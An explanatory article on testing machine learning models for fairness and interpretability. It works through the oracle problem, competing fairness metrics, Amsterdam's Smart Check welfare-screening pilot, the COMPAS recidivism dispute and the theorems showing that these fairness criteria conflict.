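# Testing machine learning models for fairness and interpretability without agreed definitions

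## What it means to test a model for fairness or interpretability

Software testing means running a program to find out whether it behaves as its makers and users require. Testers have traditionally looked for wrong outputs, crashes and slow responses. Since lenders, employers, hospitals and courts began to rely on programs that learn from data, testers have also had to assess fairness, which concerns how such a program treats different people, and interpretability, which concerns how well people can understand why it behaves as it does. Both are hard to test because a test compares behaviour with a requirement, and researchers disagree about what either word means.

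### Models, tests and oracles

A machine learning model is a program whose decision rules come from examples rather than from a programmer. Suppose a lender wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It gathers records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are measurable characteristics such as income or the number of missed payments, and a label, which is the outcome to be predicted, in this case whether the borrower defaulted or repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a pattern that connects the features to the labels, and the trained model is that pattern in a form a computer can run. The model takes a new applicant's features and returns a prediction. It is often impractical to work out the rule behind that prediction by inspecting the trained model.

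A test of any program needs an input, an output and a way to tell whether the output is acceptable. Testers call the last of these the test oracle, a term that goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes testing as stimulating a system and observing its response, which the oracle then accepts or rejects. For a program that should square numbers, the tester enters 3, reads 9, and checks that the output equals the input multiplied by itself. The paper counts anything measurable about a run as an observation, including the time it takes and the power it consumes, so a statistic over thousands of predictions can also be an observation.

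The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling desired behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Often no automatic oracle is adequate, and Barr and colleagues observe that the last resort is then a person, who brings informal expectations and knowledge of the field. Computers have become good at generating test inputs, but a tool that produces a million inputs is of limited use if somebody has to judge a million outputs by hand. Predictive models make the problem worse because people build them to answer questions whose answers they do not yet have. In a technical report on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC (2020) named the oracle problem as the main challenge.

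### Accuracy, which has a ready oracle

For one quality the lender can get round the problem. It holds back some of its past records during training and uses them as test data. The model makes a prediction for each held-back borrower, and the tester compares the prediction with what actually happened. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

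Here *m* is the number of test records, *h*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's prediction for borrower *i*, *y*ᵢ is the true label, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the prediction and label agree and 0 when they differ. "The model predicts at least 75% of the test outcomes correctly" is a testable property, meaning one stated precisely enough that a test can show whether the model has it.

The oracle here is good but imperfect. In machine learning the data act as the oracle, as Seca points out in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021), and the data can be wrong or ambiguous. An image of a bucket of oranges might be labeled "bucket" or "oranges", and a model that gives the other answer is hardly wrong. Loan records are also incomplete, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Still, two testers who accept the same labels will compute the same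 accuracy.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. Testers use a confusion matrix to see them, which is a table that counts the cases for each combination of prediction and true outcome. For example, the lender might test its model on 200 past borrowers, with the model flagging those it predicts will default.

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 56 (true positives) | 26 (false positives) |
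| **Not flagged** | 14 (false negatives) | 104 (true negatives) |

"Positive" means only that the model flagged the person. The model was right about 160 of the 200 people, so its accuracy was 80%. A model that flagged nobody would still be 65% accurate, because 130 of the borrowers repaid. The two kinds of error also harm different people, since a false negative costs the lender money and a false positive could deny a reliable applicant a loan.

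Even the false positives can be summarized in more than one way. The model wrongly flagged 26 of the 130 people who repaid, a false positive rate of 20%. Those 26 were among the 82 people it flagged, so its false discovery rate was about 32%. The rates differ because the first is a share of the people who repaid and the second is a share of the people flagged.

### Fairness and interpretability, which have none

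Suppose half of the borrowers are men and half are women. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that law or policy restricts unequal treatment based on it. The lender asks its tester whether the model is fair to both groups, and the tester splits the matrix by sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Defaulted, not flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Repaid, flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Repaid, not flagged | 40 | 64 |

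The model is 80% accurate for each group. Its false positive rate is also 20% for each, since it flagged 10 of the 50 men who repaid and 16 of the 80 women who did. A tester who defines fairness as equal false positive rates would pass the model. But the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who had repaid, is 20% for men (10 of 50) and 50% for women (16 of 32). A tester who requires equal false discovery rates would fail the model as unfair to women. A tester who requires the model to flag equal shares of each group would fail it as unfair to men, because it flagged 50% of the men and 32% of the women.

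All three testers used the same 200 records and accepted every label. They disagree about which comparison matters, so more data of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Barr and colleagues define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, and they judge practical oracles against it. An oracle is sound if it accepts only behaviour that the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts all such behaviour. The labels stand in for the ground truth when testing accuracy, but fairness has no such stand-in until someone picks a definition. According to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), it is unreasonable even for ordinary software to assume that a program has one true oracle to discover, since one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's.

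The choice of definition also changes what the tester has to run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness Testing* that a conventional oracle typically judges the output for a single input, whereas a fairness oracle has to consider people from different groups together. A tester can't see from any single row of the lender's file that its false discovery rates differ between groups. Some definitions require statistics over whole groups and others require pairs of similar individuals, so the tester has to choose a definition before knowing what inputs to collect.

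Unlike fairness, which has too many formulas, interpretability has no generally accepted one. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a component's capability to be transparent in its execution and to produce information about the relationship between inputs and outputs. It lists explainability separately, as the capability to provide information that explains outputs "in human terms". These definitions are sensible, but a tester still has to decide how much transparency is enough and which people must be able to understand the explanations.

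A feature attribution, a common kind of explanation, gives each input feature a number for its influence on a prediction. For a flagged loan applicant, it might assign a large positive number to missed payments, a small positive one to a recent change of address and a negative one to a high income. A tester could check whether these numbers match what the model computed, or whether a loan officer who reads them can predict the model's next decision. The two tests may well give different results. An exact list of 400 numbers could fail to help the officer, and a short, plausible list could omit the feature that most influenced the prediction.

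### The position in 2019

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman, Ma and Liu, 2019), a survey of the field, defines a machine learning bug as an imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. This definition suits accuracy well, but it is difficult to apply to fairness and interpretability because it depends on someone being able to state the required conditions.

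The survey covered 144 papers found by searching for keywords, following references and writing to the researchers cited. Of these papers, 38.7% tested correctness and 26.8% tested robustness or security. Fairness came third with 12.0%, or about 17 papers. Fewer than six tested interpretability. The searches paired each property with the words "test" or "bug", and the survey excluded papers that proposed a new kind of explanation without testing anything. The counts therefore show that testers had barely begun on interpretability, though there may have been a good deal of work on it elsewhere in machine learning.

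Zhang and colleagues found no consensus on how to define fairness or interpretability. For fairness, they argued that testers could still use the competing definitions directly as oracles, to detect outputs or measurements that show a model violating the definition in use. They described interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and reported that a mathematical definition remained elusive. Researchers mainly assessed it manually, by showing people models or explanations and checking whether they understood them. Zhang and colleagues called for clearer definitions, formalisation and empirical studies in different contexts, as well as research on automatically assessing interpretability and detecting violations of it. The automated work depends on the clearer definitions, because a program cannot search for violations of a property defined only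 in terms of what a person understands.

Research on fairness testing grew quickly afterwards, and 89% of the 100 papers that Chen and colleagues collected on it had appeared since 2019. Agreement on what fairness means grew more slowly. According to *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), no universal definition fits all the settings in which people use software, so engineers have to understand the application before they choose a measure. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of 45 software engineering papers, found that the most common definition was the absence of discrimination in the distribution of results, and that 19 of the papers treated fairness as a formal, mathematical property. The most common definition still leaves room for disagreement, since the three testers in the loan example would all say that they were looking for discrimination. Interpretability also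 lacks a universal definition, according to *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025), and researchers often substitute sparsity, for instance the number of nodes in a decision tree.

The lack of an agreed definition is a problem for practitioners too. De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people on four AI projects at a large South American software company. They found that fairness testing was largely ad hoc and that practitioners struggled to interpret and apply definitions of fairness. Lewis and colleagues surveyed a different group of 22 practitioners in 2025. When asked what they test or should test, respondents named accuracy most often, in about 19% of answers, and bias in about 6%. They rated interpretability and explainability among the five hardest qualities to test. Both samples are too small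 to represent the industry, but their results are consistent with each other.

Testing AI has become a recognised specialism. ISO/IEC (2025) issued a specification that applies established software-testing standards to AI systems. ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, covers acceptance criteria and AI-specific quality characteristics in its *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026). Testers therefore have more procedures to draw on than in 2019, but they still have to ask whether anyone can state fairness or interpretability precisely enough to test, and how much of the testing a machine can then do.

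### The tester's steps

Chen and colleagues describe a workflow in which engineers specify the fairness conditions, build oracles from them, obtain inputs, run the tests and examine the failures. When the property's definition is in dispute, it makes sense to add a stage between the first two in which the tester examines that definition.

Testing starts with defining the property. For fairness, a lender might require that, among applicants who repay, the model flags men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other. For interpretability, it might require that loan officers who have studied the model's explanations correctly predict its decisions on new applicants more often than officers who have not.

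Next, the tester checks the definition, mainly by asking whether a model could satisfy it and still do the harm that prompted the test. A rule that only excludes ethnicity from the features is a well-known failure, because an applicant's neighbourhood may reveal much the same information. The tester also looks for conflicts with other requirements, which can arise within a single table, as in the loan example.

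The tester then runs the model on recorded cases, or shows people explanations, and compares the measurements with a pass mark fixed in advance. Recorded cases cover only some of the inputs the model might receive in use, so the tester next searches for violations among inputs that nobody has collected. A program can generate thousands of artificial applicants and apply a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how a given change in the input should affect the output. If the rule is that changing only an applicant's sex must not change the decision, every reversed decision is a violation.

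A reported violation does not always mean that the model is at fault. Zhang and colleagues report that false alarms are common in machine learning testing and rare in traditional testing, because reliable oracles are hard to obtain. The lender's search may have produced an applicant who could not exist, or a wrong label may have moved a rate across the pass mark. The tester has to rule out such causes before asking anyone to retrain the model.

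## Choosing a definition of fairness

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built and tried out Smart Check, a model that screened applications for welfare benefits. It gave each application a risk score and sent those above 0.56 to the enforcement department for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home, though a flag did not mean rejection. The city tested the model for bias and let outsiders test it too, so the same model can be judged by several definitions of fairness.

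The figures below come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. They compare applicants with and without Dutch citizenship under the original model. TP, FP, TN and FN stand for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
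| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake.

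These percentages are enough to rebuild both confusion matrices. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 34.58, 13.70 of them wrongly and 20.88 correctly. The 13.70 made up 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, so there were 13.70 / 0.2586 = 52.98 such applicants, and the model did not flag 39.28 of them. The remaining 26.14 needed investigating but were not flagged. The same steps give the non-Dutch column.

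| Per 100 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigating, flagged (TP) | 20.9 | 35.4 |
| Did not need it, flagged (FP) | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Needed investigating, not flagged (FN) | 26.1 | 24.3 |
| Did not need it, not flagged (TN) | 39.3 | 22.6 |

The model wrongly flagged more applicants per 100 in the non-Dutch group than in the Dutch group, but it also correctly flagged many more, so a smaller fraction of its flags in the non-Dutch group were wrong. This results from a difference in base rates, the share of each group that truly has the outcome being predicted. According to the labels, 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants.

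In the formulas below, *A* is a person's group, *X* is their features, *Y* is the true outcome and *Ŷ* is the model's prediction. For Smart Check, *Y* = 1 means the application needed investigating and *Ŷ* = 1 means the model flagged it.

### Leaving out the protected attribute

The simplest candidate is fairness through unawareness, which requires that the model never receive the protected attribute:

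$$\hat{Y} = f(X), \quad \text{where } X \text{ does not contain } A$$

One definition of fairness rests on the moral idea that some facts about a person are irrelevant to a decision, so the decision-maker should not look at them. A tester needs only the list of features a model uses to check whether the model meets this definition.

Smart Check meets a definition of fairness that only requires a model to leave out protected attributes. Its developers excluded gender, nationality and age from its 15 features, which included the applicant's assets and number of past addresses. They also tried to avoid proxies, which are features such as postcodes that can stand in for a protected attribute. The model still flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the term redundant encoding for the traces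 of a removed attribute in other features. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's own developers, gives the example of a school admissions model that still selected hardly any foreign applicants after its administrator removed nationality from the features.

Removing features can also cause harm. Diabetes during pregnancy is an important predictor of heart disease in women and has no counterpart in most men. Weerts (2026) points out in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that a model trained without this feature may predict less well for women.

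### Equal shares flagged

Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of every group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Support for demographic parity can rest on the belief that the groups do not really differ in the relevant respect, whatever the records suggest, or on the belief that they differ only because of disadvantages that should not be held against anyone a second time. Testing for it requires only the model's decisions and each person's group, so mistakes in the labels cannot distort the measurement. Smart Check fails this test by more than 18 percentage points.

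Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, make two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and at random among those from the other, so long as it approved the same share of each. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group. Second, even a perfect model would violate demographic parity if base rates differ between the groups. For example, breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a screening programme that invited equal shares of both would serve neither group well.

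A conditional version partly addresses this by comparing only people who are alike in some relevant respect. In an invented example from Weerts, an employer's model selects 60% of male applicants and 33% of female applicants. The rates are 40% for men and 30% for women among applicants with little work experience, and 80% for both among those with a lot. Experience explains most of the gap. Whether it justifies the gap depends on why the women had less experience, which the selection data cannot show.

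### Equal errors for people with the same outcome

Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people whose true outcomes are the same. Their criterion, equalised odds, requires

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

This means equal false positive rates when *y* = 0 and equal true positive rates when *y* = 1. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. A perfect model always passes, which removes the second objection to demographic parity. The moral idea is that group membership should make no difference to predictions for people with the same outcome. The definition also puts the burden of poor prediction on the organisation using the model, because a model that is accurate only for the majority fails, which gives the organisation a reason to collect better data about everyone else.

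Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalised odds that protects only people with the favourable outcome. In lending, it requires that those who would repay have an equal chance of getting the loan, but it sets no requirement for those who would default. For Smart Check the favourable outcome is not needing an investigation, so equal opportunity amounts to equal false positive rates. The original model failed this test because, among applicants who did not need investigating, it left 74% of the Dutch and 56% of the non-Dutch unflagged. It also failed the other half of equalised odds, since it flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who did need investigating and 59% of the non-Dutch.

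This definition requires more data than demographic parity. The tester needs to know the true outcome for everyone, including the people the model did not flag, whom an organisation has little reason to investigate.

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cutoff for everyone, black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity required a separate cutoff for each racial group. Equalised odds required two cutoffs per group and a lottery for people who scored between them. A lender would therefore have to take race into account to meet either criterion.

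Equalised odds can also condemn a model that many people would think fair. Suppose that income alone determines whether someone repays a loan and that one group earns more than another. A score based purely on income then fails, and the correction is to adjust each score according to the person's group, so that two people with the same income get different scores. Hardt and colleagues set this beside a second situation, in which the most accurate score combines a borrower's financial record with group membership itself, or with a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. That score looks much more like profiling. They then chose the distributions so that the two situations produce identical data. With *Y* = 1 now standing for repayment, the chance of repayment at score *r* is the same in both,

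$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid R=r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}$$

and each group's scores are spread in the same way. No test that uses only scores, outcomes and group membership can tell the two apart. To do so, a tester would have to know what the features mean and what causes what.

### Equal meaning for a flag or a score

A tester who requires equal false discovery rates compares people with the same prediction instead:

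$$\Pr(Y=0 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = \Pr(Y=0 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b)$$

Under this definition, a flag should be equally good evidence against anyone who receives it. If a third of the flags on one group are mistakes and half of those on another, an official who treats all flags alike is unfair to the second group. The measure also requires little extra data collection, because it needs true outcomes only for the people flagged, and the organisation will usually investigate them anyway.

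The false discovery rate does not measure how many of a group's innocent members the model flags. If two thirds of the applicants in a group needed investigating, a model that flagged all of them would have a false discovery rate of 33%. That is lower than Smart Check's rate for Dutch applicants, even though every innocent applicant in the group would face an investigation.

Calibration extends the same idea from flags to scores. A model is calibrated within groups if people with the same score *R* have the same chance of the outcome whichever group they belong to:

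$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=b) \quad \text{for every score } r$$

A stricter form of calibration also requires the score to equal the chance of the outcome, so that seven in ten people who score 0.7 have the outcome. Calibration matters most when officials see the score and use their own judgement. Testing it takes a lot of data, because each group needs enough people with known outcomes at each score level.

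A calibrated score can still produce different false discovery rates across groups. If the flagged members of one group all score 0.9 and those of another all score 0.6, the rates will be about 10% and 40%. Hardt and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a score that makes the fullest possible use of group membership will pass a calibration test, because it already includes all the information group membership gives about the outcome. In their view, calibration shows that a model has used the protected attribute efficiently, which does not mean that it protects anyone from discrimination.

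### Comparing individuals

All the definitions since unawareness belong to group fairness, the family that requires some rate to be equal across groups. A model can satisfy any of them and still treat a particular person absurdly. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues formalised in 2012, requires similar people to receive similar decisions:

$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x, x')$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities with which the model assigns each possible decision to person *x*, *D* measures how far two such sets differ, and *d* measures how far the two people differ in ways relevant to the task. The difference in treatment may not exceed the difference between the people. The tester needs no labels or protected attribute, but does need *d*, and there is no generally accepted way to obtain it. A popular choice is the straight-line distance between the features, but if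 those are age in years and income in euros, a gap of ten years counts the same as a gap of ten euros. The definition is also awkward for any model with a sharp cutoff, because applicants who scored 0.55 and 0.57 on Smart Check could be alike in almost every respect and still get opposite decisions.

Counterfactual fairness, introduced by Matt Kusner and colleagues in 2017, compares a person with an imagined version of the same person:

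$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}=1 \mid X=x, A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow b}=1 \mid X=x, A=a)$$

The left side is the chance of a flag for someone in group *a* with features *x*. The right side is the chance for that same person had they belonged to group *b*. Their other features may differ too, because group membership may have affected their schooling, and schooling may have affected their income. The definition captures a common complaint about discrimination, "this would not have happened to me if I were a man". Testing it requires a causal model showing which characteristics influence which. The City of Amsterdam warns developers that people rarely agree on such a model, and that removing every feature connected with the protected attribute may make the model much less accurate. Breast cancer screening is again a difficult case, because a good model would give most women a lower risk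 score had they been men. This violates the definition, though few people would object to the reason.

Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. All of them checked whether groups were over- or under-represented among the people selected, and looked at error rates where they could. They rarely used individual or counterfactual fairness.

### What happened in Amsterdam

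The city wanted Smart Check to flag fewer applicants than its caseworkers did while finding a larger share with real errors. More than half of the city's investigations of applications had found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and an investigation could delay money that people urgently needed. Officials therefore focused on wrongful flags. They chose to equalise the third measure in the table, the share of each whole group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured how efficient the predictions were rather than how they affected vulnerable groups.

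The measure they chose has a weakness that the rebuilt tables make visible. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not need investigating:

$$\frac{FP}{\text{everyone}} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \times \frac{FP+TN}{\text{everyone}}$$

Only 40% of non-Dutch applicants were innocent, against 53% of Dutch applicants, so even a high false positive rate among the non-Dutch means that a modest share of the whole group is wrongly flagged. If the city had reduced that share to the Dutch level of 13.70% with the base rates unchanged, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 26% for Dutch applicants. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been about a third more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch applicant.

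The original model did badly by the city's own measure. The city tested it on applications from 2021 and early 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had checked its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations seldom do, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

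The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others while the algorithm learned. Among cases labelled as needing investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among cases labelled as not needing it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so features that happened to indicate nationality became less useful for predicting the label. On the old applications, the Western and non-Western shares became almost equal. The city reported on the model's public page in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

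Lighthouse Reports found that as the reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the gap in false discovery rates widened. This conflict arises mathematically when base rates differ. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared relatively worse after the reweighting. The city had not examined parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could treat migrants equally overall and still treat migrant women, for example, unequally.

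In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In a sample of that size, some of this may be due to chance. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. According to a more favorable project account by the City of Amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, which left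 no parallel human decisions for comparison.

All these results depend on labels that may be wrong. The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and it admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to see problems in a foreigner's file, some innocent foreigners would be labelled guilty, and wrongly flagging them would count as a success. The training cases were also unrepresentative, because more than half needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged around 7% of beneficiaries. That mismatch probably explains why the model flagged too many people in the pilot, which a higher cutoff could have fixed, but it does not explain why the bias changed direction.

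Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project's manager had wanted perhaps another year of testing. In March 2022, an advisory council that included benefit recipients had called for an end to the project, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the model. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. One of the model's developers has said that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision.

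Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests for city staff to run and received only totals. They saw no sign of altered numbers, but they had to trust the city. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model differ from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding. Because the totals cover one characteristic at a time, they cannot settle de Zwart's objection about migrant women. It is also unclear which data produced the Dutch and non-Dutch figures in the tables above. The high base rates resemble those in the training data, but the gap in wrongful flags, 17.68% against 13.70%, matches the 30% difference reported for the 2021–22 applications.

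### Narrowing the choice

A tester can rule out some definitions of fairness by asking certain questions, but cannot calculate which definition is right. The City of Amsterdam recommends a decision tree, developed at the University of Chicago, that asks whether the model's intervention punishes or helps people. A fraud investigation harms people who are wrongly selected, so the tester should look most closely at false positives. With a subsidy, the people harmed are those who are eligible but not selected, so the tester should compare false negatives instead.

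The next question in the tree is whose treatment should be equal. For a punitive system, if the concern is for everyone in a group, whatever their true outcome, the measure to compare is the share of the group wrongly flagged, which Amsterdam used for Smart Check. If the concern is for innocent people, it is the false positive rate, and if it is for the people flagged, it is the false discovery rate. Each answer favours somebody, which is a good reason to ask the people the model will affect as well as its developers. Showing them filled-in tables with different patterns of error helps, since few people have a settled opinion about false discovery rates in the abstract.

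An earlier question in the tree is whether the tester trusts the labels. Every group definition except demographic parity depends on the labels, so any faults in them affect the test. Weerts describes an American model that assigned extra medical care by predicting each patient's health costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the model scored black patients as less in need. Its predictions could have looked fair when measured against costs. Testers cannot find such a problem from the dataset alone, because they need to know what the label means and how people produced it. For untrustworthy labels the tree recommends counterfactual fairness, which relies instead on a causal model that may also be wrong. Demographic parity does not use the labels, but it ignores real differences between groups. Amsterdam would not have reached the measure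 it chose if it had answered "no" to the question about labels.

The law further restricts which definition an organisation can choose, but does not prescribe one. Dutch law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Decisions covered by the law may not explicitly use a protected characteristic, with a few exceptions such as some measures to help disadvantaged groups. Dutch law therefore might not allow the separate cutoffs by race that equal opportunity required for the American credit scores. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice particularly disadvantages a protected group without objective justification. To justify such a practice, an organisation must show that its aim is legitimate and that its method is suitable, proportionate and no more intrusive than necessary.

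A gap in selection rates or error rates can be evidence of such a disadvantage. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in an interim ruling that exam-monitoring software could discriminate indirectly if its face detection worked less well for people with dark skin. But fairness metrics don't measure whether the aim was legitimate or whether a less harmful method was available, and Weerts concludes that no metric can replace a court's judgement. For example, a lawful breast cancer screening programme fails demographic parity, and a model that passes every group test might still break the law by directly using a protected characteristic.

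## Why no single formula settles what is fair

Several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict mathematically, so a model usually can't satisfy all of them. Each definition also captures only part of what people mean by fairness. Both problems came up in a 2016 dispute over a risk score used in American courts.

### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS software scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. It counted a score of 5 or more as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

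| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of the white ones. It also missed 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black ones. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same for both races, which is roughly true in the table, where 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

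Northpointe also criticized the statistics. ProPublica conceded in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that four of 10,985 defendants in one analysis had overlapping time intervals, but said that excluding them would not change the result. It had also found matching errors in about 4% of a sample of 400 cases. Such mistakes are too small to explain a gap of 21 percentage points. Both sides had calculated their rates correctly but disagreed about which rates should be equal.

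### How the rates are connected

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why both sides could be right. Northpointe's measure was the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the model's flags that were correct, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. Let *p* be a group's base rate and TPR its true positive rate.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and the model catches TPR × *pN* of them. These true positives make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so the total number of flags is TPR × *pN* / PPV. Subtracting the true positives leaves the wrong flags:

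$$FP = \frac{TPR \times pN}{PPV} - TPR \times pN = TPR \times pN \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

The group contains (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome. Dividing the wrong flags by that number gives the false positive rate:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a model has a PPV of 75% and a TPR of 60% in both groups.

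| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total (75% rightly) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model catches the same share of true cases in each. Yet someone who is not a true case is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. This difference comes entirely from the base rate *p*, because *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second.

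Equalising the false positive rates makes another measure worse. If the first group's rate were lowered to 5% with its PPV kept at 75%, the model could flag only 100 people in that group, 25 of them wrongly, and would catch 15% of the true cases instead of 60%. If the second group's rate were instead raised to match the first group's, the model would wrongly flag 160 people in the second group, and the PPV there would fall to 43%.

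In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If the score had performed as well for white defendants as for black ones, with a PPV of 63% and a TPR of 72%, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in recorded base rates, though that difference may reflect how police make arrests.

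### What the theorems forbid

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score meets the stricter form of calibration within each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.

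A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, whether by software or human judgment.

A short proof follows from an argument by Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*. A calibrated score averages out to the base rate in each group. Let *s*₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and *s*₀ that of people without it, each the same in groups *a* and *b*. Then

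$$p_a = p_a s_1 + (1-p_a)s_0 \quad \text{and} \quad p_b = p_b s_1 + (1-p_b)s_0$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$p_a - p_b = (p_a - p_b)(s_1 - s_0)$$

If the base rates differ, *s*₁ − *s*₀ must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

Chouldechova's identity allows one more exception for models that only flag people rather than score them, though few real models come close to it. If such a model never flags anyone wrongly, it has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It could also catch the same share of true cases in each group, such as 60%.

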